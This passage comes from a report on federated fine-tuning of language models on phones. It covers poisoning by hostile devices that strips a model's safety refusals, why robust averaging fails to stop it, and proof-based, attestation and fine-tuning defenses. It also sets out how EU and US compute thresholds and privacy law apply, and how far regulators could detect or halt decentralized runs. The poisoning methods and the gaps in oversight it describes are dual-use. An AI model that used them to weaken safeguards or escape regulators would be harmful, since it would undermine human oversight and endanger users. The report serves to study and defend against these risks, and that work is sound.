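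Ordinary users can cause similar harm unintentionally if their conversations contain toxic text. *FedDetox* (2026) proposes filtering individual examples on the device before training. The usual safety filters are too large to run on a phone, so it would need a much smaller one. Such a filter works alongside secure aggregation, but only on phones that run it as intended.

### Averages that resist bad updates

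A plain average gives one bad value a lot of influence. Suppose five phones change a weight by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 5.00. The average is 1.024, although four of the five changes are 0.04 or less.

Robust averaging reduces the influence of the outlier. The median of the five values is 0.03. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, giving 0.033. A norm limit, which works like the clipping used for privacy, shortens any update longer than a fixed length. With a limit of 0.05, the average becomes 0.034. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbors.

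Some of these methods also discard contributions from honest but unusual users. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on image recognition with 1,000 devices. Plain averaging and norm limits both reached 86.6% accuracy, the median reached 84.2%, and Krum reached only 46.9%.

Against the safety attacks, robust averaging hardly helped. This table gives the percentage of answers judged safe, with 30% of the devices hostile in every row except the first:

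| | Ye and colleagues, weaker attack | Ye and colleagues, stronger attack | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile devices | 66 | 66 | 76 |
| Plain average | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| Best robust average | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| Each team's own defense | 84 | 83 | 77 |

Ye and colleagues explain that updates from honest and hostile devices look alike because both train the model to do nearly the same thing, which is to answer the question in detail. When the researchers compared the directions of the updates, the hostile ones did not form a separate group.

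Their own defense works on the combined adapter, without inspecting individual updates. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and ordinary answers written by another language model. This made the model safer than it had been without an attack. In a larger test with 100 devices, 30 of them hostile, the defense raised the share of safe answers from 9% to 82%.

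Tao and colleagues instead look for hostile updates directly. Before fine-tuning starts, they train a simple classifier on example updates from honest and hostile devices. During fine-tuning, the classifier checks the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, and the server gives less weight to updates from suspicious devices. The classifier detected a difference between honest and hostile updates that comparing updates with one another had missed, but it may not detect attacks unlike its examples.

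In its most successful version, each device also trains a second adapter, used only as a sample for the classifier. An attacker who controls the device's software could train that adapter on harmless text while corrupting the real one. The simulated attackers did not try this because they changed only their data.

### Checking an update that nobody may read

These defenses conflict with secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of the updates. A median requires every phone's value for each weight, Krum compares complete updates, and the classifier needs each update as input. The server can't even enforce a norm limit, because each phone clips its own update. A modified phone could skip the clipping, and the masks would keep the server from seeing that its update was a thousand times too long.

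Phones can avoid part of this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing the number. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) presents them as a complement to secure aggregation. A phone could prove, for example, that its update is within the length limit, or even that it carried out a training step correctly. More detailed proofs require more computation on the phone, so practical systems keep the statements simple.

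*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around such a proof. Each phone encrypts its update and proves that the hidden values are within the allowed range. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and a small group of phones helps it recover the key to the sum but not the keys to the individual updates. One aggregation takes three rounds of messages, while the best earlier system takes 9 to 13 with 1,000 phones. The server has to wait for slow phones in every round, so fewer rounds mean less waiting. But each phone does about 1.6 times as much computing as in the earlier system.

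*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has each phone publish a commitment for every value in its update. A commitment hides the value but prevents the phone from changing it later. Each commitment typically takes 32 bytes, so an adapter with 1.9 million values would need about 61 MB of them, 16 times the adapter's own size. Sending them would take about eight seconds on a typical home connection and eight minutes on a slow one. The design also allows signatures that expose repeated submissions from one device without identifying its owner.

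None of these proofs shows that an update is good for the model. In Armadillo, an attacker's phones can still submit any update within the allowed range, and a phone that trains normally on harmful text produces an update of normal length.

The coordinator can still examine the combined model, since secure aggregation reveals the sum. It can test each new version, discard a round that makes the model worse, and, before release, apply the repair used by Ye and colleagues. But testing finds only the problems the coordinator tests for. A backdoor triggered by a phrase the coordinator doesn't know would probably go undetected, and if the coordinator does find a problem, it can't tell which phones caused it.

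### How many phones could an attacker control?

In the safety experiments, 20% to 50% of the devices were hostile. For an app like Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, 20% would be 200 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, argued in 2021 that such numbers are unrealistic. They estimated that an attacker could feed bad data to at most about 0.1% of the devices in a large production system, and could take over the software on at most about 0.01%. On a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at their assumed price of $25 each. The attacker would also have to evade security software and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much control over people's phones could make more money from bank fraud or ransom demands.

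They tested attacks at these levels on two image tasks and a set of shopping records. With bad data on 0.1% of devices, plain averaging lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. With directly manipulated updates from just 0.01% of devices, plain averaging lost about 4, 9 and 10 points on the three datasets. With norm limits or other robust methods, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of the devices were hostile.

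The study covers only attacks that try to lower a model's overall accuracy. Changing its answers to a few kinds of question is easier, partly because honest users' updates may not counteract the change. For example, people's ordinary messages contain few dangerous requests, so honest updates might do little to restore a model's refusals as a small group of attackers weakens them over thousands of rounds.

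Later work also disputes how well production settings protect a model. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. *FedDetox* cites evidence that corrupting 0.5% of the examples can undermine a common method of training on human preferences. That is five times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic, but careless users could reach it without an attacker buying phones.

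The argument also depends on the fleet being very large. If an outside developer's app had 100,000 users, an attacker could buy enough phones to make up 1% of the fleet for about $25,000. None of these studies tested whether a language model stays safe when 0.01% to 0.1% of the devices training it are hostile, so the risk to a large fleet could be anywhere from negligible to serious.

### Attestation and protected servers

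Device attestation makes it harder to attack the system with simulated phones or altered operating systems. A phone's hardware holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the phone's software. The coordinator checks the signature before it accepts an update. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite SafetyNet, Android's attestation service at the time, as one obstacle an attacker would face. However, a genuine phone running the correct app can still train on harmful text.

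A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the device can prove which training program produced an update. Daly and colleagues cite Intel's OpenFL, in which a protected server checks the code that ran on each participant's machine before using the result. This check stops participants from making up updates, but not from training on bad data.

In Google's newer system, phones upload encrypted data and the server computes and clips the updates inside TEEs, so a hostile phone can choose only what data to send. The program inside the TEEs could also run a classifier like the one Tao and colleagues designed, or filter out harmful examples, without showing Google anyone's data.

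Checks for harmful updates would have to preserve the privacy guarantee. Methods like Krum choose which updates to keep by comparing them, so one person's data can change whether other people's updates count, and that person's influence may exceed the clipping limit. Applying a fixed test to each update separately largely avoids this problem. Google would still have to decide what the test should reject, and attackers could study any test written into the training program, because Google publishes that program.

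## Which laws would apply to a model changed this way?

In Europe, privacy law would apply to almost any company that trains a shared model on people's phones, however little computing the phones do. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States would usually add no duties, because they apply only above amounts of training compute that a realistic federated run does not reach. None of these laws depends on whether training happens in a data center. The best-known US rule that did was a reporting duty for large computing clusters, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

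### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act defines "general-purpose" loosely, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test based on training compute and the model's outputs. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this test can still be excluded if it does only one task, such as transcribing speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less compute can count as general-purpose.

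Whether a model reaches the threshold of 10²³ FLOP depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but stays below the threshold, with only 3.3 trillion training tokens. Google's phone-trained keyboard models are far below it. A model with 10 million parameters would have to train on about 1.7 quadrillion tokens to reach it.

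Under the EU AI Act, a provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

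These duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, including inside an app in an EU app store. They apply regardless of where the company is based, where the model was trained, or on what type of hardware.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, have them recalled, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

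### Whose model is it after the phones have changed it?

If Apple trained an adapter for its own built-in model on its customers' iPhones, the Commission would regard the result as the same model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all later development by the provider or on the provider's behalf, before or after release. Apple would therefore have to keep the model's documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy to the new training, however little compute the phones had used.

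This broad view of a model can also delay a provider's duties. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. Because later versions count as the same model, this grace period may still cover a version released now, as the European Commission acknowledges in its FAQ.

A developer who trains someone else's model through an app is a downstream modifier. The Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

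If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. This limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

A federated run has thousands of participants, but probably only one of them would legally count as the model's provider. When several people or organizations develop a model together, the Commission says the provider is usually the project's coordinator, or sometimes the project itself. It also recognizes that the party doing the training may not be the one in charge, and that contracts can help show who is. A phone owner who agrees to take part is therefore very unlikely to be a provider. A loose group of volunteers with no company behind it would be harder to classify.

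### The one-third rule in numbers

For most language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B, the open model that Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned on an iPhone, on about 11 trillion tokens. The training took 6 × 3 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model is general-purpose by the Commission's test. A third of this is about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

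Adapter training costs about 4 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6. A modifier that trains an adapter on D′ tokens therefore crosses the line when:

4 × P × D′ > ⅓ × 6 × P × D, or D′ > D / 2

Whatever the model's size, an adapter crosses the threshold only if it trains on more than half as many tokens as the original model did. For SmolLM3-3B, that means more than 5.5 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would not discourage people from modifying small models.

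A million recent iPhones with enough text would process 2.4 trillion tokens a night and exceed the limit during the third night. A more realistic run of 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 iPhones in each, would process about one trillion tokens, or 18% of the limit. The fine-tuning that made Covenant-72B a chatbot would reach 0.3% of the limit.

Most phones would also hold too little text. To supply 5.5 trillion tokens in equal shares, each of the 8.5 million phones behind Google's Japanese keyboard model would need about 650,000 tokens, roughly 20 times as much as the median person had in the movie-tagging test.

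A service that trains continuously could still reach the threshold. It would need five or six of the 3,000-round runs, which would take nearly four months, or seven months at the pace of Google's keyboard training. The guidelines do not settle whether successive runs by the same modifier are added together, or whether 150 adapters trained side by side on different groups of phones count as one modification or 150.

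### What counts as training compute

A coordinator could not stay below a compute threshold by splitting the training across millions of phones. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute means all the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which includes the phones' work. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission uses a broader, cumulative total. When a developer averages several sets of weights, that total includes the compute used to train each set.

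When counting the operations performed on phones, a developer can leave out the forward passes that gradient checkpointing repeats. Operations on 4-bit numbers count the same as any others. For an ordinary model, the operations used to compute updates that arrive too late to be averaged probably do not count, because those updates never change a parameter, but the guidelines do not discuss this case.

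Compute is harder to count when phones only run the model. In INTELLECT-2, volunteers' machines did most of the arithmetic by generating answers for a central cluster to train on. The cumulative count includes compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards most of it. Under the narrower count for ordinary models, generating answers may not qualify as a direct contribution to the update. The same project could therefore report very different totals depending on which definition applied.

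The Commission accepts any estimation method that should be accurate to within 30%. One option is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. A coordinator with dozens of phone models could hardly do this well. Counting tokens would be easier, because each phone can report how many it trained on.

### What a modifier would owe

A modifier that crosses the threshold is responsible only for its own changes. It must document them, apply a copyright policy to the new data and publish a summary of that data. With secure aggregation, the coordinator never reads the text, so it could describe it only in general terms, such as "messages typed by adults in Brazil". If the original model poses systemic risk, the changed model does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties.

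Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork if they do not charge for the model. The Commission treats a demand for personal data as a kind of payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A developer that gave its model only to people who let their phones join the training would therefore probably lose the exemption.

### State laws in the United States

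California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to much larger models. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer must publish a short report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

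SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore cannot avoid the law by stopping just short of the threshold and calling the rest fine-tuning.

The wording is less clear about someone who makes a small change to another company's frontier model. If the computing power used for the original training counts, even a tiny modification would exceed the limit. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that another company's compute does not count. The question hardly matters for phones, since they could not hold a model as large as such training usually produces. A company that also develops frontier models would have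 to report to the state on those, but not on a three-billion-parameter model in its phones.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026. The original applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the amended version drops the cost test and covers the same models as California's law. It probably also treats fine-tuning in much the same way as California's law.

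The amendment also adopted California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large frontier developers have to register by that date, and registration was already open in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

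The federal government opposes laws like these. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Six months after the order, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing such laws anyway.

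The table compares these thresholds with the two fleets described earlier, both training an adapter for a three-billion-parameter model:

| Threshold | FLOP | Nights for a million iPhones | Runs of 3,000 rounds with 6,500 iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fallback, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| EU one-third rule for SmolLM3-3B | 6.6 × 10²² | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| EU fallback, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 110 | 280 |
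| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 340 | 840 |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 3,400 | 8,400 |

The last two thresholds also count the base model's original training, but including it would change the figures by at most 2% for a model this small. A million iPhones would need 3,400 nights, or more than nine years, to reach the state threshold.

### Rules tied to computing clusters

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set separate reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and for computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. A company had to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

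A million iPhones can sustain about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and their theoretical peak is higher. The rule would not have covered even a fleet that exceeded 10²⁰, because its phones would be in millions of homes on ordinary internet connections. The coordinator's own hardware, such as the 14 machines on which Google trained keyboard models, would have been far too small to require reporting.

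In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required cluster operators to identify their customers and to be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model. The law firm ZwillGen lists several of the bill's stricter requirements that SB 53 left out, including third-party audits and a way to shut a model down completely.

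Cluster rules have a practical advantage over rules about models, because a regulator can check a building, its power supply and its chip purchases without knowing anything about the training. Federated fine-tuning leaves none of these to check, so reviving the 2023 rule would not cover phone fleets, although it could still cover the data center where a company trained the base model.

### Personal data and access to the phone

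The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the processing of personal data, regardless of how much compute is used. Training on a message that identifies someone counts as processing personal data, even if the message never leaves the phone. The controller, the party that decides why and how the data is processed, is responsible. In federated learning, this is normally the company that writes the training program and sends it to the phones. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a party can share this responsibility without having access to the data, so a company could not avoid it on the grounds that it never sees the messages.

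Someone who trains a per-user adapter at home for private use is probably exempt from the GDPR, which excludes purely personal and household activities. That exemption is unlikely to cover a company that pools that person's update with thousands of others for its product.

The company needs a legal ground for the training, which can be consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. Information about health, religion or political opinions needs a further justification, usually explicit consent. People's messages contain a lot of this information, as well as information about friends and relatives who never agreed to the training. The company has to tell users what it is doing and collect no more data than it needs. If the risk to people is likely to be high, it must also assess that risk before it starts.

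A separate law protects the device itself. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known as the reason for cookie banners, requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or gains access to information already there. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal. Consent is not required when the storage or access is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

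Federated training probably counts as both storage and access, because the phone receives a model and a training plan and later sends something back. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, took the view in guidelines completed in 2024 that a company gains access when its software computes a result on a device and sends that result to a server. An update fits this description, and the encrypted examples that phones upload in Google's newer system fit it even more clearly. In practice the coordinator would probably need consent. A company could argue that the training is necessary for the keyboard, but a keyboard works without it, and the improvement mostly benefits other people.

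In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening both sets of rules, partly by recognizing AI development as a possible legitimate interest under the GDPR.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* in 2025. It regards keeping raw data on the device as a real privacy advantage because the company collects less, but it warns against treating updates as anonymous. If someone can trace an update to a person and use it to reconstruct text, the update is personal data, so the GDPR also applies to sending and combining it.

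The finished model may also contain personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said a model is anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from it is insignificant, taking into account all the means they might reasonably use. Differential privacy is good evidence of anonymity, but the law sets no maximum privacy budget. A smaller privacy budget would give a company a stronger case.

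If the model is not anonymous, deletion requests are difficult to fulfill. A phone can easily drop out of future rounds, but its earlier updates are already mixed into the shared weights, and secure aggregation hides them from the coordinator.

Under the GDPR, privacy regulators can order a company to stop processing data and can fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the GDPR the strongest existing law against an unwanted phone fleet in Europe. But it is meant to protect the people whose data goes into training, and has little to do with what the changed model can do. If a coordinator sent public text to the phones and used them only for their processors, most of the GDPR's requirements would no longer apply, though the coordinator would still need the owners' consent to use their devices.

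### Do compute thresholds miss the changes that matter?

Compute is popular with lawmakers because developers can calculate it before training begins. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and increasing either tends to make a model more capable. A test of dangerous abilities would be more relevant, but a company can run it only once the model exists, and the result depends on who runs it. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

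Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), writing from their experience as compliance professionals, criticize the one-third rule in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. They object that a modification can substantially change a model's behavior and risks while using very little compute. They also point out that companies often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. The Commission's fixed limits help when that figure is missing, but they do not address the first objection.

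Experiments on adapters support the first objection. Morris and colleagues made a model much better at word problems by training only 13 numbers, and Ye and colleagues undid much of a model's safety training with three hostile devices. A fleet could do either with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. Legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, whom Endal and colleagues cite, would count fine-tuning as a substantial modification, along with any parameter change that disables a model's safeguards.

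Defenders of the threshold can reply that it was meant only as a first filter. The guidelines' test is whether a model has changed significantly, and the one-third rule only indicates when this is likely. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

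In practice, companies may treat the compute threshold as the rule itself. The European Commission tells them in a separate Q&A that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A small developer reading this is unlikely to investigate whether an adapter trained with little compute has changed the model's capabilities.

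For the most powerful models, the Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should anticipate smaller ones. If a few hours of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, the company that released the weights should have considered that in the risk assessment the law already requires.

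That reply does not work for the models that phones can train. SmolLM3-3B used about a fiftieth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so its provider has no duty to assess such risks, and neither does anyone who modifies it with little compute. How serious this gap is depends on how dangerous a small model can become. Small models are improving, partly because developers train them on the outputs of much larger ones, a method called distillation. The EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

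In passing SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

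## Who could see such training, and who could stop it?

A regulator that knew about a federated training run on phones could usually stop it with an order to the one company that runs the coordinator. Finding out about the run is harder, because the coordinator may need only a few ordinary servers. The evidence would be in app stores, on people's phones and in the company's records. A volunteer network without a single operator would be harder to stop. Such networks have so far run on data-center chips, graphics cards and Macs instead of phones, and they still depend on a few services that a regulator could identify.

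### What phones cannot take over

Phones can compute all the gradients, but somebody still has to pick the phones for each round, combine their updates and send out the new model. This takes little computing. Adding up rank-8 adapters from 6,500 phones takes about 12 billion additions, which a laptop can do in less than a minute. But the machine that does this needs an internet address that every phone can reach, and someone has to own or rent that machine.

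Phones cannot easily bypass that machine by connecting to one another. Home routers and mobile networks normally block connections that start from outside, so two phones need a third machine to help them connect. Software for volunteer networks handles this fairly well. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a training network whose software connects about 90% of pairs of machines directly and the rest through relay servers.

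Researchers have also designed federated learning without a server, in which devices pass updates to their neighbors until all of them have roughly the same average. Alexander Long of Pluralis reviews these designs in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), a paper on collectively trained models, and notes that they typically assume a fixed network and participants who can trust one another. Phones that join for ten minutes a night do not meet either condition.

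The central part of a training system can still be very small. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated answers and a single Nvidia B200 chip trained the model on them. The 8.3-billion-parameter model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 63%. The Macs uploaded their answers to one storage folder on Cloudflare's servers and downloaded new weights from it, never connecting to the trainer or to one another. Closing that folder would have stopped the run, but one chip and some rented storage would not attract a regulator's attention.

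Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of centralization. A network is algorithmically centralized if copies of the model synchronize through one server, and operationally centralized if an organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. Federated fine-tuning on phones is normally centralized in both ways. When they wrote, no training protocol had removed every central element.

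### Three cases of control

How much a regulator could do depends on who runs the coordinator and who controls the software on the devices:

| | Phone maker or operating-system owner | App developer | Volunteer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the coordinator? | The company | The developer, usually on rented servers | Several operators, or a program on a blockchain |
| Who can put training software on devices? | The company, through updates | The developer, within the limits of the store and operating system | The project's programmers, if volunteers install it |
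| Who holds the combined model? | The company and the phones | The developer and the phones | Every participant, or nobody if the network splits the model |
| What could a regulator demand? | Records, model versions, a halt and a replacement model from one company | Records and a halt from the developer; removal of the app from the store; account records from the server host | Removal of files from storage companies; changes from the programmers; little from anonymous volunteers |

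The parties could technically meet these demands. A regulator's legal power to make them depends on the country and often on the size of the model.

When Google trains a model for its keyboard, it writes the training program, chooses the phones, distributes the app and keeps the resulting model. It could end a run at once by sending phones no more work. But no outside store reviews operating-system updates, so training software shipped in one could reach people's phones without independent review.

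An app developer has less freedom to train models on users' devices than Apple or Google does. Apple's limits on background work already keep apps from training a large model on an iPhone 17 Pro while the screen is off. Either company could stop federated fine-tuning in every app on its platform by tightening its background limits, or in one app by removing that app.

Volunteer networks spread control more widely, but each of the large ones has had some central component. In Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B run, a program called a validator scored participants' updates and chose which ones counted in each round. Participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare storage, which Miahi also used. An earlier run with the same scoring system, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), required no approval or identification from contributors. A regulator could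 therefore have approached the validator's operator or Cloudflare, but neither would necessarily have known who the contributors were.

Psyche's coordinator keeps the list of participants and moves the training run from one stage to the next. It is a smart contract, a program that runs on the many independent computers of the Solana blockchain, so no single hosting company can switch it off. Participants can get the current model from one another or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Hugging Face removed its copy, the participants would still have theirs. Psyche began as a test network that only approved participants could join.

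Pluralis called its 2025 run on consumer graphics cards permissionless, meaning open to anyone, but it had an authorizer that admitted machines, seed nodes that newcomers contacted first, and trainers that directed data between participants. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that in a September 2026 run with a 13-billion-parameter model, participants passed data directly to one another instead of through centralized trainers. A shared metadata store still helped them coordinate. The developers are gradually removing the central parts, so a regulator cannot count on finding the same ones in later networks.

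A decentralized training run can also depend on whoever controls the payments. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing to AI projects. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported an allegation by Covenant's founder that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the network in practice and had suspended payments to Covenant. Steeves responded publicly without addressing the claims. If the allegation is true, one person could cut off the payments that kept contributors in the run, so a regulator might have needed to reach only him to stop it.

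### What a watch on data centers would miss

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware it needs. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) gives the usual reasons why this can work: governments can detect and measure computing hardware and deny people access to it, and only a few companies supply it.

Federated training on phones weakens most of these advantages, since there is no building, power connection or chip order to inspect. Governments also cannot use export controls to take back phones that people already own.

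The company that hosts the coordinator would see a small customer exchanging files with many home connections, much as a photo backup service does. Rules that make cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power would not cover this one. A regulator who watched only large data centers could see the base model's original training but would miss the fine-tuning on phones.

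Phones make training more visible in other ways. Millions of people would have the software, and any researcher among them could take the app apart and record its network traffic. Phone owners might notice a model download of almost 2 GB, or a long training session that used half the battery. A company that owns the operating system could avoid most of these signs by training for a few minutes at night with a model already on the phone.

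### What stores, signatures and company records could show

Apple and Google check apps before admitting them to their stores. A reviewer can see which permissions an app requests, whether it contains training software, and what its developer says about the data it collects. But the coordinator sends the training plan and adapter after this check, and because the app treats them as data, Apple and Google may never review them. The same app could train a model to suggest emoji one month and to answer medical questions the next.

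A digital signature shows who published an app and whether anyone has altered it since. This makes it harder for an outsider to slip training code into a popular app, and it gives a regulator an account to trace. Apple can revoke the certificates that iPhone apps need, and Google can disable harmful apps on many Android phones. But a signature on the app does not cover the data it downloads later. Android owners can install apps from outside Google's store, and iPhone owners in the European Union can install apps from outside Apple's, although Apple still checks those apps.

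A regulator could learn the most from the company's records. The coordinator has to track which version of the model it sent out, which training plan the phones followed and how many updates it combined. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the coordinator still has the combined model after every round. With saved copies of these versions, a regulator could test the model before and after training instead of relying on the company's description.

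This works only if the company keeps the records and the regulator knows to ask for them. A small developer might delete old versions to save money. Apple and Google could require developers to disclose which apps train shared models, giving regulators a list of companies to contact.

### Public logs of training programs

Google's newest system has a public log of the programs allowed to process people's uploads. Outsiders can check it without a regulator's order or a participating phone. An example entry published by Daly and colleagues includes a maximum zCDP privacy budget of 0.58, a limit an auditor could check directly in the program.

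The log lists the programs that Google may run on the uploads, but a listed program might run many times or never. The log also omits the settings that Google loads while a program runs. These could include the starting model, which matters to anyone who wants to know what the finished model can do.

The finished model goes to Google and does not appear in the log, so an auditor could confirm that the program added enough noise without knowing whether the model had learned something harmful. The log also does not show how Google tests the model, combines it with others or installs it on phones. A company that trains models some other way does not have to publish a log.

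A similar log could cover training on phones. The company would publish each training plan in the log, and the phone would refuse any plan not listed there. An operating-system owner could require this of every app. Regulators would then see new training tasks when they started, though they would still need the resulting models to judge the effects.

### The argument over decentralized training

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds will not last. He wrote the article after the 2024 veto of California's SB 1047. As computing gets cheaper, he says, a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies. If lawmakers raise it, more efficient training lets capable models fall below it. He notes that some models with eight billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks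 18 months after its release.

Ball sees decentralized training as another problem. If a data center has to identify only its largest customers, a developer could spread a run over several data centers and stay below the limit at each one. He mentions training on millions of personal devices as the most extreme possibility but considers it unlikely. He thinks policymakers should assume that they do not control AI and build institutions that can deal with its effects.

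His point about efficiency applies to phones, because the models that fit on them keep improving. His point about customer checks applies even more strongly, because a phone fleet's coordinator rents too little computing to need to split it up. Thresholds on a model's total training compute, however, also include the computing done on the phones.

Pluralis sees the loss of central control as an opportunity. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) says the company wants to create an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few large AI developers. He expects networks to start with narrow products, including adapters that change a model's style or the safety behavior its developer gave it. A phone fleet could also train such adapters. Regulators may worry most about these adapters, which Long presents as a useful early product.

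Long also argues that paid networks could gather far more computing power than any company. He estimates that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. This argument does not apply to phones, because each phone has to hold the whole model and training on very large cohorts of phones adds little.

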